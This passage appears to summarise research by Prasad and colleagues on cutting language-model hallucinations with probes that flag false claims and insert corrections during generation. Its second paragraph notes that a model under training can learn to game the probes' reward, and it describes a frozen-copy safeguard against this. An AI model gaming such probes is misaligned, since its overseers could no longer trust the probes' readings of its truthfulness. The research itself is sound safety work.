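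The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model, without hurting performance on standard tests. It generates 32 corrections for each suspect claim and uses the one the probes rate highest. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from corrections and retractions, and 35 from inserting these into the text as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely. With the original model, which lacked this training, the alarms and inserted corrections alone reduced hallucinations by roughly 30%.

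This approach doesn't require anyone to find the neurons responsible for a false claim. However, training can make the probes less reliable, because the model learns to produce whatever they reward. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes during training on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the new model's text. The new model can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations, though it could still learn to write corrections that the probes wrongly reward.
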